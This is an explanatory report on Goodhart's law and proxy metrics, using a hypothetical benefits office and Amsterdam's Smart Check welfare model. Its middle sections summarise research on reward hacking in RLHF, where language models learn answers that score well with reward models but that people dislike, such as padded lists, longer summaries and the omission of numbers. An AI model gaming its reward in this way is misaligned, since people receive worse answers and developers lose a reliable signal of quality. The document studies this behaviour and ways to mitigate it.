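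The ceilings also have to be low enough to leave time for the unmeasured attributes. With ceilings of 6, the optimiser spends 72 hours on the measured attributes, which leaves 28 hours, enough for a level of at most 3.7 on each of the others. With ceilings of 7, only 2 hours remain. To set a good ceiling, the office therefore needs some idea of how much time the unmeasured work takes, even if it can't measure the results.

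Floors help with a different problem, which can arise even when the score includes every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that runs a restaurant and counts both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. If it gives meals too much weight, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that when the range of possible states is bounded, a score that rewards every attribute can still lead to the worst of the Pareto-optimal states.

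In the benefits office, suppose the score includes all four attributes but weights the overpayments attribute ten times as heavily as each of the others. The optimiser raises that attribute to 9.9 and leaves the rest at about 1, for a total of 12.8. That is less than the 14.1 it reaches with just two equally weighted metrics. With a floor of 4 on every attribute, the total is 19.2 under the same weights. Floors can therefore protect attributes that the score undervalues, but only ceilings on the measured attributes give any protection to unmeasured ones.

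### Changing the metrics over time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the optimiser hold every unmeasured attribute constant, so that it can raise its score only by doing some real good. They admit this is difficult, because the set of unmeasured attributes is probably large and partly unknown.

The other option is to update the score. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. Suppose the office uses all 100 hours to reach a level of 7 each for overpayments and prompt payment, and 1 each for letters and telephone help. Moving an hour from overpayments to letters lowers the overpayments level by 0.07 and raises the letters level by 0.41. Letters and telephone help are now much more sensitive, so the office should measure those two instead.

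By Theorem 3, an efficient optimiser that works on the most sensitive attributes increases total value as long as the attributes don't change much before the next review. If the office waits too long, the optimiser lowers the two attributes it used to increase, and the total drops from 16 to 14.1. Once all four attributes are at 5, they are equally sensitive, and no further change increases the total. If the office can also hold the unmeasured attributes constant, it can reach this best state by always putting the most and the least sensitive attributes in the score.

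Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute at some point, as well as its effect on total value. An office that could do this would hardly need proxies. A less ambitious strategy is to optimise a proxy and stop on noticing that things in general are getting worse. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, but an office that used it in the earlier example could stop close to 18.8 instead of ending at 14.1. The warning has to come from outside the score, for instance from claimants who complain that they can't reach anyone by telephone.

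### Passing every item on a fairness checklist

Fairness criteria also leave gaps, however many an office adopts. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem covers a broad class of criteria that compare an average in two groups, such as the selection rate, which is the average of a yes-or-no decision. If the two groups' data differ at all, a tool can pass any finite checklist of such criteria and still fail another one.

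Suppose the office compares the share of claims with risk scores above 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the northern and southern districts match on all three. In each district, 5% of claims score above 0.9 and 20% score between 0.6 and 0.9. But the claims in this middle range all score 0.65 in the north and 0.85 in the south. If the office later decides to flag everything above 0.8, it will flag 5% of northern claims and 25% of southern ones. A fourth check at 0.8 would reveal the problem, but the districts could still have different distributions of scores between 0.8 and 0.9.

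The proof treats the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and a tool passes exactly when that distance is zero. A checklist that covers only north–south and east–west would miss an arrow pointing straight up. Any arrow that passes the whole list must point in a direction the list doesn't cover, and a new criterion in that direction would detect it. Unlike the conflicts between calibration and error rates, an undetected difference can occur even when the groups have the same base rate.

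Tolerance bands allow the arrow to reach a little way in each direction. Suppose m criteria are independent, in the sense that their directions are at right angles, and use the same scale. If each gap is at most ε, then by Pythagoras' theorem the checklist accounts for a total difference of at most

√m × ε.

If the groups differ by more than the checked criteria can account for, they also differ on some unchecked criterion. The total difference is the largest gap that any criterion of standard size could detect, and it is not measured in percentage points. Four criteria with a tolerance of 0.05 account for at most 0.10. If the total difference is 0.13, the unchecked part is at least √(0.13² − 0.10²), or 0.083, which is more than any of the four bands allows. Small permitted gaps also add up, so a total difference of 0.15 could pass nine criteria with a gap of 0.05 on each.

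Well-chosen criteria shrink the unchecked remainder. The best ones follow the directions in which the two groups' combined data vary most. Matsui Smola and Smola assume a limit on how much of the group difference can lie in directions where the data hardly vary. The worst possible remainder then depends on the variation in the first direction the list leaves out. Under their weakest assumption, for example, doubling a long list roughly halves this remainder if variation in the jth direction falls in proportion to 1/j².

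They tested this on the COMPAS records and two sets of American income data. The remainder stayed below the theoretical limit in all three, and on COMPAS it was too small to measure after two criteria. This makes the theorem much less alarming in practice. However, like the principal components in Miron and colleagues' work, the two criteria are mathematical combinations that would be hard to explain to a defendant.

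Another objection is that many of the violated criteria have no moral importance. If southern claimants were more likely to have a surname beginning with M, a criterion that compared the groups on this would fail, but nobody would have suffered an injustice. The theorem treats any difference in the data as a possible violation, which is far stricter than what most people mean by fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola themselves warn that following a checklist blindly can make predictions less useful for the sake of criteria that hardly matter in the case at hand, and they want people to choose criteria deliberately.

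The objection is right. A finite list can completely cover a limited class of criteria. If the office decides that only six features matter, in any weighted combination, six criteria are enough. But it has to defend the choice of those six features, and the gap at 0.8 shows that an unchecked difference can matter a great deal to the people it affects.

### Why rare, very large errors matter

A proxy can also be nearly right almost all the time but occasionally have a very large error, which an optimiser is likely to find. The frequency of such errors therefore matters a great deal in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, where a metric is the goal plus an error.

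If the errors are normally distributed, huge ones almost never happen, so a very high score is still a sign of a good option. Huge errors are also rare under a power law, but far more common. Under one such law, errors above any large threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. Suppose each option's true value on the goal lies between 0 and 1, its score is that value plus an error, and the office considers only options that score at least 11. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 10, so its average score is 16. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 11, so its average score is 16.5. Among the top scorers, the worse option therefore tends to score higher.

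This is how the strong form of Goodhart's law arises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that the correlation between metric and goal among the top options can fall to about −0.5, even when the errors are very small on average. With still more selection, the chosen options are no better than options picked at random. A ceiling on the metric could exclude the range of scores where this happens, but the office would have to know how the errors behave to set it well. If, however, exceptionally good options are more common than exceptionally large errors, a very high score is strong evidence that an option is good.

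They also simulated software that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the software has shown before. The metric used to choose between versions of the software underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the metric, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version for the goal scored 56,539 on it. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling because it is very simple.

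These calculations assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, except in one worst-case example. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and changes the definitions. Under the new definitions, the law is *strong* if optimising the metric drives the goal to its minimum, *weak* if the goal stays short of its maximum, and *benign* if the metric becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. The earlier power-law example, in which the goal ends up at its ordinary average, is strong under the 2024 definition and weak under the 2025 one.

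They find that the law stays benign when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, whatever the relationship between the two. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. At very high thresholds, the goal averages 80% of the threshold if the two are unrelated, 71% if they tend to rise together with a covariance of 1, and 100% if one tends to fall as the other rises, with a covariance of −1.

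Large errors are much more harmful when they tend to occur where the goal is low. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal has an average of 1 and the error follows a power law. If the threshold is 100 times the smallest possible error, the average goal among the selected options is about one ten-thousandth. If the power law makes large errors rarer, that average falls to about one millionth. Rarer errors do more damage here because they are a stronger sign of a low goal. To judge a proxy, an office therefore has to know where large errors occur as well as how often.

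Ordinary testing may miss such errors. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy can match people's judgements of the other three settings and still give the crash the highest score. They also prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, however small the tolerance and the share of cases allowed to exceed it, some proxy passes the test but gives its highest score to the worst possible state. They construct this proxy by adding a narrow spike to an accurate one. They say it is not especially natural, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Still, if an audit finds a proxy within 5 points of the truth in 99.9% of cases, an optimiser may choose a case from the other 0.1%.

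### When combining proxies helps

If one proxy is occasionally very wrong, an office could use several and hope that they are not all wrong about the same option. It is easier to fool one evaluator than several, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare this approach to judging a student by different examinations, or a scientific result by several independent reviewers.

Several metrics protect better than one only if their errors differ. Suppose a vendor tries 10,000 versions of a tool, all of them bad, and each metric wrongly passes 1% of bad tools. With one metric, about 100 versions pass. With two metrics whose errors are independent, about one version passes both, and with three such metrics there is about a 1% chance that any version passes them all. If the three metrics make the same errors, about 100 versions pass all three, just as with one.

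Metrics drawn from the same records are likely to share errors, which remain hidden even when all the metrics agree. In the hospital case, both measures of cost depended on who had received care, and a patient who never sees a doctor also has no recorded chronic conditions. Results from a home visit or a blood test offered to everyone would be more likely to have different errors.

How the office combines the proxies also matters. If four proxies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, their average has an error with a standard deviation of 5. But if one proxy is wrong by 1,000, the average is wrong by about 250. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as prone to extreme errors as its worst member, and recommend methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of extreme values. A separate floor for each proxy offers similar protection, because a high score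 on one proxy then can't offset a low score on another.

Neth adds that even a set of proxies can miss something nobody can measure. No theorem in either Goodhart paper shows how much combining metrics helps when their errors are partly related, as they usually are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list this question as a direction for research, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave how to aggregate metrics to future work.

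## Do several metrics reduce over-optimisation in experiments with trained models?

To test whether extra metrics help, a researcher needs an optimiser, metrics for it to raise, and a more trustworthy measure that it doesn't optimise. A benefits office rarely has that last measure. People who train language models often have something close to it, so they can detect over-optimisation, where a score keeps rising after quality has started to fall.

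Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is

σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward model scores answers to predict which of two people will prefer. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Developers then optimise the language model for a high score. The reward model is only a proxy for human preference, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a language model may find answers that score highly but that people don't like. This is known as reward hacking.

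Developers usually optimise a language model's answers for a score in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, researchers use KL divergence to measure how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling, they calculate it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 when n is 12,500. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the model close to the original.

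*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive. The gold model labels the data used to train smaller reward models, and later scores the optimised answers. In these experiments, optimising a smaller model's score for long enough could lower the gold score.

### Five reward models instead of one

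An ensemble combines the outputs of several models that do the same job. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of five reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's choices because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The five reward models learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples.

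They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is the variance of the five scores times a constant.

Suppose four of the reward models give a bad answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 10, while all five give a decent answer 3 points. The averages are 3.6 and 3, so averaging selects the bad answer. The lowest scores are 2 and 3, so the second rule selects the decent one. With a constant of 0.5, the third rule does too, because its penalty for disagreement lowers the bad answer's score to −1.5. Taking the lowest score resembles setting a floor for every metric.

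The baseline was the average result of optimising for each reward model alone. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules only reduced it when there was no KL penalty, but adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Larger reward models and more training data also helped, and the ensembles improved results further.

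Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours ensembles because the wrong labels had no consistent bias. Human annotators can make consistent mistakes, such as preferring longer answers regardless of content, and five reward models trained on their labels may all learn to reward length.

### When all five make the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human judgements instead. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversation, and writing summaries that stick to the facts in the source. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members had separate early training (pretraining) with ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, whose members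 differed only in the final stage of training.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed in only 26% of cases if they had been pretrained separately, and in 43% if they shared pretraining. A developer who had validated one of these models would not have seen that its top choice depended so much on a random seed.

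Ensembles again improved the results. A larger reward model, used as the judge, scored the best-of-64 summaries higher than the original model's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90.0% with a separate-pretraining ensemble. These ensembles used the average of their members' scores. Using the lowest score instead did slightly worse, reaching 88.3% with separate pretraining, so the advantage of cautious rules in the earlier study doesn't hold everywhere.

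Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the ensembles. This table gives the judge's average score for conversational replies when the researchers used their smallest reward models and averaged the scores within each ensemble. A weaker KL penalty allows stronger optimisation.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
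| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality fell the first time the penalty was halved. With an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, quality still improved at the first halving and fell only at the second. Ensembles of larger, separately pretrained reward models showed no such decline in the range tested, although the results from the other judge were less favourable.

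That other judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data. It revealed more reward hacking than the first judge did, which had been trained on the same data as the reward models. An auditor who builds a check from a tool's own training records may likewise underestimate the damage.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that every reward model in an ensemble scored highly. In the conversations, lists made up about 8% of both the replies people had preferred and those they had rejected, but about half of the replies after training with an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original posts. In the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles helped little with this task because all the reward models gave such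 summaries higher scores.

When every member gives a bad answer a high score, even the lowest of the five scores is too high. Pretraining the five members separately did not eliminate these shared errors.

### Keeping each score within limits

Tolerance bands usually apply to metrics that measure different things, unlike the members of an ensemble, which all estimate the same thing. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of such bands in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, and scored each line on two metrics. METEOR measures how closely the line's wording matches the line in the transcript. The intent score measures whether the two lines do the same thing, such as asking a question or giving information.

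Their trusted measure was the average of six other text statistics, three for overlap with the real line and three for variety. When they trained the model to maximise METEOR alone or intent alone, the trusted measure first rose and then fell. They call the METEOR or intent value at which the trusted measure starts to fall that score's *proxy point*.

The METEOR and intent scores are correlated, so the best limit for one depends on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicted the trusted measure from both scores, and set the limits at its highest point. These limits, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, worked better than the limits they had found for each score separately.

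Next they had to make the model respect the limits. Their main method gives each score a weight that changes during training:

closeness to the original model + Σ μᵢ(Vᵢ − θᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the current value of score i, θᵢ is its limit and μᵢ is its weight. If a score is too low, the algorithm increases its weight. Once the score is high enough, the weight falls. In the version with exact targets, the weight can become negative, so that a further rise counts against the model. A weighted sum with fixed weights has no such brake.

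Moskovitz and colleagues compared several versions, each with five random seeds:

| Rule | What the model optimises | Result on the trusted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A weighted sum of both scores | Baseline |
| Floors | Closeness to the original model, with both scores at or above their limits | Better than the baseline |
| Exact targets | Closeness to the original model, with both scores at their limits | Slightly better than floors by the end |
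| Ceilings | The weighted sum, with both scores at or below their limits | Worse than floors or exact targets |

The comparison was reasonably fair to the baseline. It used the best weights from ten trial runs, and the researchers also needed ten runs to find the limits. When they trained the baseline and the exact-target version for three times as long, the exact-target version was more stable.

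The poor result for ceilings is a problem for using tolerance bands to limit optimisation. The ceilings kept both scores below their limits, but Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because the model had to raise the scores and hold them down at the same time. Floors worked better because the main goal had changed. Once both scores were high enough, training no longer rewarded the model for raising them further, so it could stay close to the original. This is satisficing, though the intent score still drifted above its limit. Likewise, a ceiling on a metric may work badly for the benefits office if the office still rewards the vendor for increasing that metric.

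The results also depended on where the limits were set. With limits 10% too low, the model improved quickly but levelled off at a lower quality. With limits 10% too high, it pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Another version of the method searches for the limits during a single training run, but it also requires repeated checks against the trusted measure.

Moskovitz and colleagues chose the six statistics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both scores, rather than to imitate human ratings. The experiment therefore shows that limits can help when a turning point exists and someone can find it, but it doesn't show how often real metrics have one. It covers only one small model and one kind of conversation, and the researchers ask for tests on other tasks and with more scores.

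### Newer remedies

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method of Moskovitz and colleagues as a baseline, but with one learned reward model instead of several scores. The study repeated the search for the turning point several times and used the most conservative value, a sensible precaution when the estimates vary.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need or to make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable add-ons (LoRA) were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles with separate final layers. It also cites work on the importance of diverse reward signals, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found about pretraining. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a single reward model designed to be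 cautious. It is trained to predict people's choices accurately while giving low scores to a language model trained to obtain high ones.

Over-optimisation remains a problem even with several metrics. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), aggressive optimisation of an imperfect proxy inevitably harms real quality once the model has moved far enough from its starting point. Many of the remedies it describes restrain the optimiser rather than add metrics, for example by stopping training early or keeping the model closer to its original version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system with hostile prompts, safety tests and human judgements that were kept out of training.

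A rubric is another way to train on many metrics. A grader, which may be a language model, marks each answer on a list of criteria, and the developer uses the total as the reward. For a letter from the benefits office, the criteria might be that it states the deadline, explains the decision, names a contact and sounds respectful.

The ensemble results are a reason not to count these as four independent checks. If one grader marks the whole list and is too generous to confident prose, a vague but confident explanation may get full marks on several criteria. Adding up the marks also lets a polite tone make up for a missing deadline, unless the developer sets a minimum mark for the deadline. The office can check the deadline with a simple date search, which is unlikely to share the grader's errors. To test whether the explanation makes sense, it could ask claimants to say in their own words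 why the office reduced their payment.

### Do conflicting goals act as a regulariser?

Dai and Xiao argue that training a model on conflicting goals makes it more reliable on new data because the conflict acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. They describe three mechanisms.

The first concerns the gradient of each objective, which gives the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters. Two objectives conflict when their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. Two gradients of length 1 add up to a step of length 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart, but only 1 if they are 120 degrees apart. Dai and Xiao conclude that conflict stops any one objective from dominating and narrows the gap between results on training data and on new data.

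Shorter steps alone don't justify that conclusion, since a developer can also shorten them by lowering the learning rate. Dai and Xiao also cite two training methods, PCGrad and CAGrad, as evidence, but their own reference list describes both as ways to reduce conflicting gradients. If a model improves when an algorithm reduces the conflict, that is hardly evidence that the conflict was helping.

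The second mechanism is that conflicting objectives leave a developer with a large Rashomon set of nearly equally good models to choose from or combine. Having these options is useful, but it doesn't make any particular model more reliable.

The third mechanism is the most plausible. A second objective can stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Dai and Xiao mention medical imaging with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a finished model can depend on any one patient's data. Such a model can't memorise individual patients as easily, so it could well do better at another hospital. But the benefit would come from limiting memorisation, which a conflict between, say, precision and the cost of printing letters doesn't do.

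Dai and Xiao quote numerical gains for PCGrad and the third mechanism, but their citations are so unreliable that nobody should repeat the figures without checking the originals. Their reference list has two entries with different authors for the PCGrad paper, and two more for the CAGrad paper. For a result about sentiment in text, they cite a paper that they describe elsewhere as a way to adjust a classifier's error rates after training.

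Even a real regularising effect would only reduce overfitting, where a model does well on its training records and badly on new ones. An over-optimised metric can be wrong on both sets of records, and regularisation would not correct that. In the hospital case, it would have made the cost predictions steadier, but cost would still not have measured illness.

### Without a gold model

Welfare, credit and hiring tools give an optimiser less room than language models do. A language model can write almost anything, including answers quite unlike those the reward model learned from, while a risk tool only gives each claim a score. A developer who keeps the best of 100 versions of a tool reaches a KL divergence of 3.6 by the best-of-n formula, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500 answers. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that an office shouldn't expect gains as large as 75% from an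 ensemble, because optimising a single metric probably does less damage in these tools.

The larger difference is that the benefits office has no trusted measure it can apply to every case as the experiments did. Coste and colleagues' largest best-of-n test took 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model could score all 12.5 million. The benefits office has to pay an investigator to check each claim. To estimate within about 5 percentage points what share of overpaid claims a tool misses, it would need roughly 370 overpaid claims. If 10% of claims are overpaid, that means investigating about 3,700 claims chosen at random.

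Unlike the language-model researchers, the office can test every version of the tool on the same 3,700 claims, because whether a claim is overpaid doesn't depend on the tool. The researchers need a new judgement for each new answer from a model. But if the vendor keeps choosing the version that does best on the office's sample, the sample becomes another target for optimisation. The office should therefore withhold the results from the vendor and replace the sample from time to time.

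Lenders and employers have a harder task because they don't see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid the loan or done the job well. A lender could approve a small random group of people it would normally refuse and accept the losses, but few employers would hire at random. Without information about rejected applicants, they can still use varied metrics and set limits, but they can't locate the turning point that Moskovitz and colleagues used to choose their limits.

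Even a careful investigation is an imperfect gold standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people want, for example when an annotator chooses an answer that only appears to be right. Similarly, an investigator can record an overpayment that a tribunal later rejects. If the office never corrects its sample after appeals, it will favour tools that reproduce the investigators' mistakes.

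## What happened when such tests were applied to welfare and hiring decisions?

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model very similar to the hypothetical benefits office's tool, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. American employers have been subject to a simpler test for much longer, the four-fifths rule, which sets a fixed floor for one fairness metric.

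### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists who obtained the city's model. The city wanted software to do the first screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

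Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch state had earlier used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's income, assets and housing situation, the number of addresses on file, and whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It used an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see which inputs raised a score. Smart Check flagged an application for investigation if it scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee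 then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it shared the hypothetical tool's weakness of having no data on applications that nobody had investigated. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

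### Four ways to count false alarms

The technical analysis behind the story is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the city's first model on four metrics:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
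| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these metrics show the model treating non-Dutch applicants more harshly. The second, which is 100% minus precision, shows the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. As with COMPAS, an assessor could have called the model biased against either group, depending on the metric they chose.

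The city chose the third metric, the *false positive share*, because officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. They argued that the second metric focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

That is a humane reason, but the chosen metric makes the gap look small. By the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, in the last row, they were 1.7 times as likely. The two ratios differ because the base rate implied by the figures was about 47% among Dutch applicants and 60% among non-Dutch ones. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the group's false alarms were spread over fewer people. Even if the city had achieved perfect equality on its chosen metric, with 14% of each group wrongly flagged, a Dutch applicant with a sound application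 would have had a 26% chance of being flagged at those base rates, and a non-Dutch one a 35% chance.

Lighthouse Reports describes equal shares as the city's aim but gives no figure for how large a gap the city would accept. The team knew the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias. Without a clear limit, though, somebody would have to judge after each test whether the gap was small enough.

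### Testing and reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

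The team also ran the same test on the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers' decisions were biased in the opposite direction to the model's, with more false alarms for women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct it, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The developer multiplies the weights of the 40 investigation-worthy Western applicants and the 40 non-Western applicants who were not investigation-worthy by 1.25, and those of the two remaining groups of 60 by 0.83. Each group now counts as about 50 cases, so nationality is no longer correlated with the outcome. Nationality is not an input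 to the model, but reweighting makes other inputs less useful for prediction if they predicted the outcome only because they were linked to nationality. Amsterdam adjusted the weights in these directions, and only for nationality.

It worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the project could continue because the model was fair.

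Yet the model had become fairer on only one metric, for one characteristic. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents with sound applications had already been more likely to be flagged than other people, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city didn't notice because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. This was another case of narrow optimisation, this time of a fairness metric. A ceiling on the gap for parents might have caught the problem, but the city would first have had to consider parents as a group to check.

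Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole. The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality on several metrics at once, but they allow small gaps on all of them. They also don't imply that reweighting for nationality must make things worse for parents. It did in these data, but it could have made things better for them in others.

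Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model can be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city would find such biases hard to detect.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could have consequences. (The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) The table shows which group had more false alarms at each stage.

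| | Caseworkers | First model, tested | Reweighted model, tested | Reweighted model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Still men | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned and changed direction. The model's main purpose was to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Accounts differ on how well the city could compare the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible.

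Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess of flags arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is likely given that cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. For example, if half of all applications deserve investigation, a tool with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% is right in 75% of its flags and wrongly flags 10% of applicants. If only 7% deserve investigation, a tool with the same error rates is right in 18% of its flags and wrongly flags almost 19% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, and the city could easily have set one.

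Why the bias reversed is less clear. Some of it may be chance, since 1,600 applications leave few false alarms in each group. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those of earlier years. The reweighting applied a fixed correction based on old cases. If nationality was less closely linked to the 15 inputs in the new applications, that correction would have been too large and reversed the bias. This is a guess, but it fits the change for nationality better than the change for sex, for which the city had made no correction.

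There are reasons for some caution about these figures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions.

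### What the tests achieved in Amsterdam

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

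The metrics contributed much to this decision, exposing the first model's bias before it could affect anyone and the second model's within months. But good results on past applications didn't predict good results on new ones. Without the pilot, the city would have put the reweighted model into general use on the basis of test results that indicated it was fair. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

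The city also held the model to a standard that it didn't apply to its staff. When the pilot ended, caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, even if it didn't look like one. A tolerance band that applies only to software can lead an office to return to a worse process. In this case nobody could tell whether the caseworkers were worse than the model, because the city had not compared them on the same applications under the same conditions.

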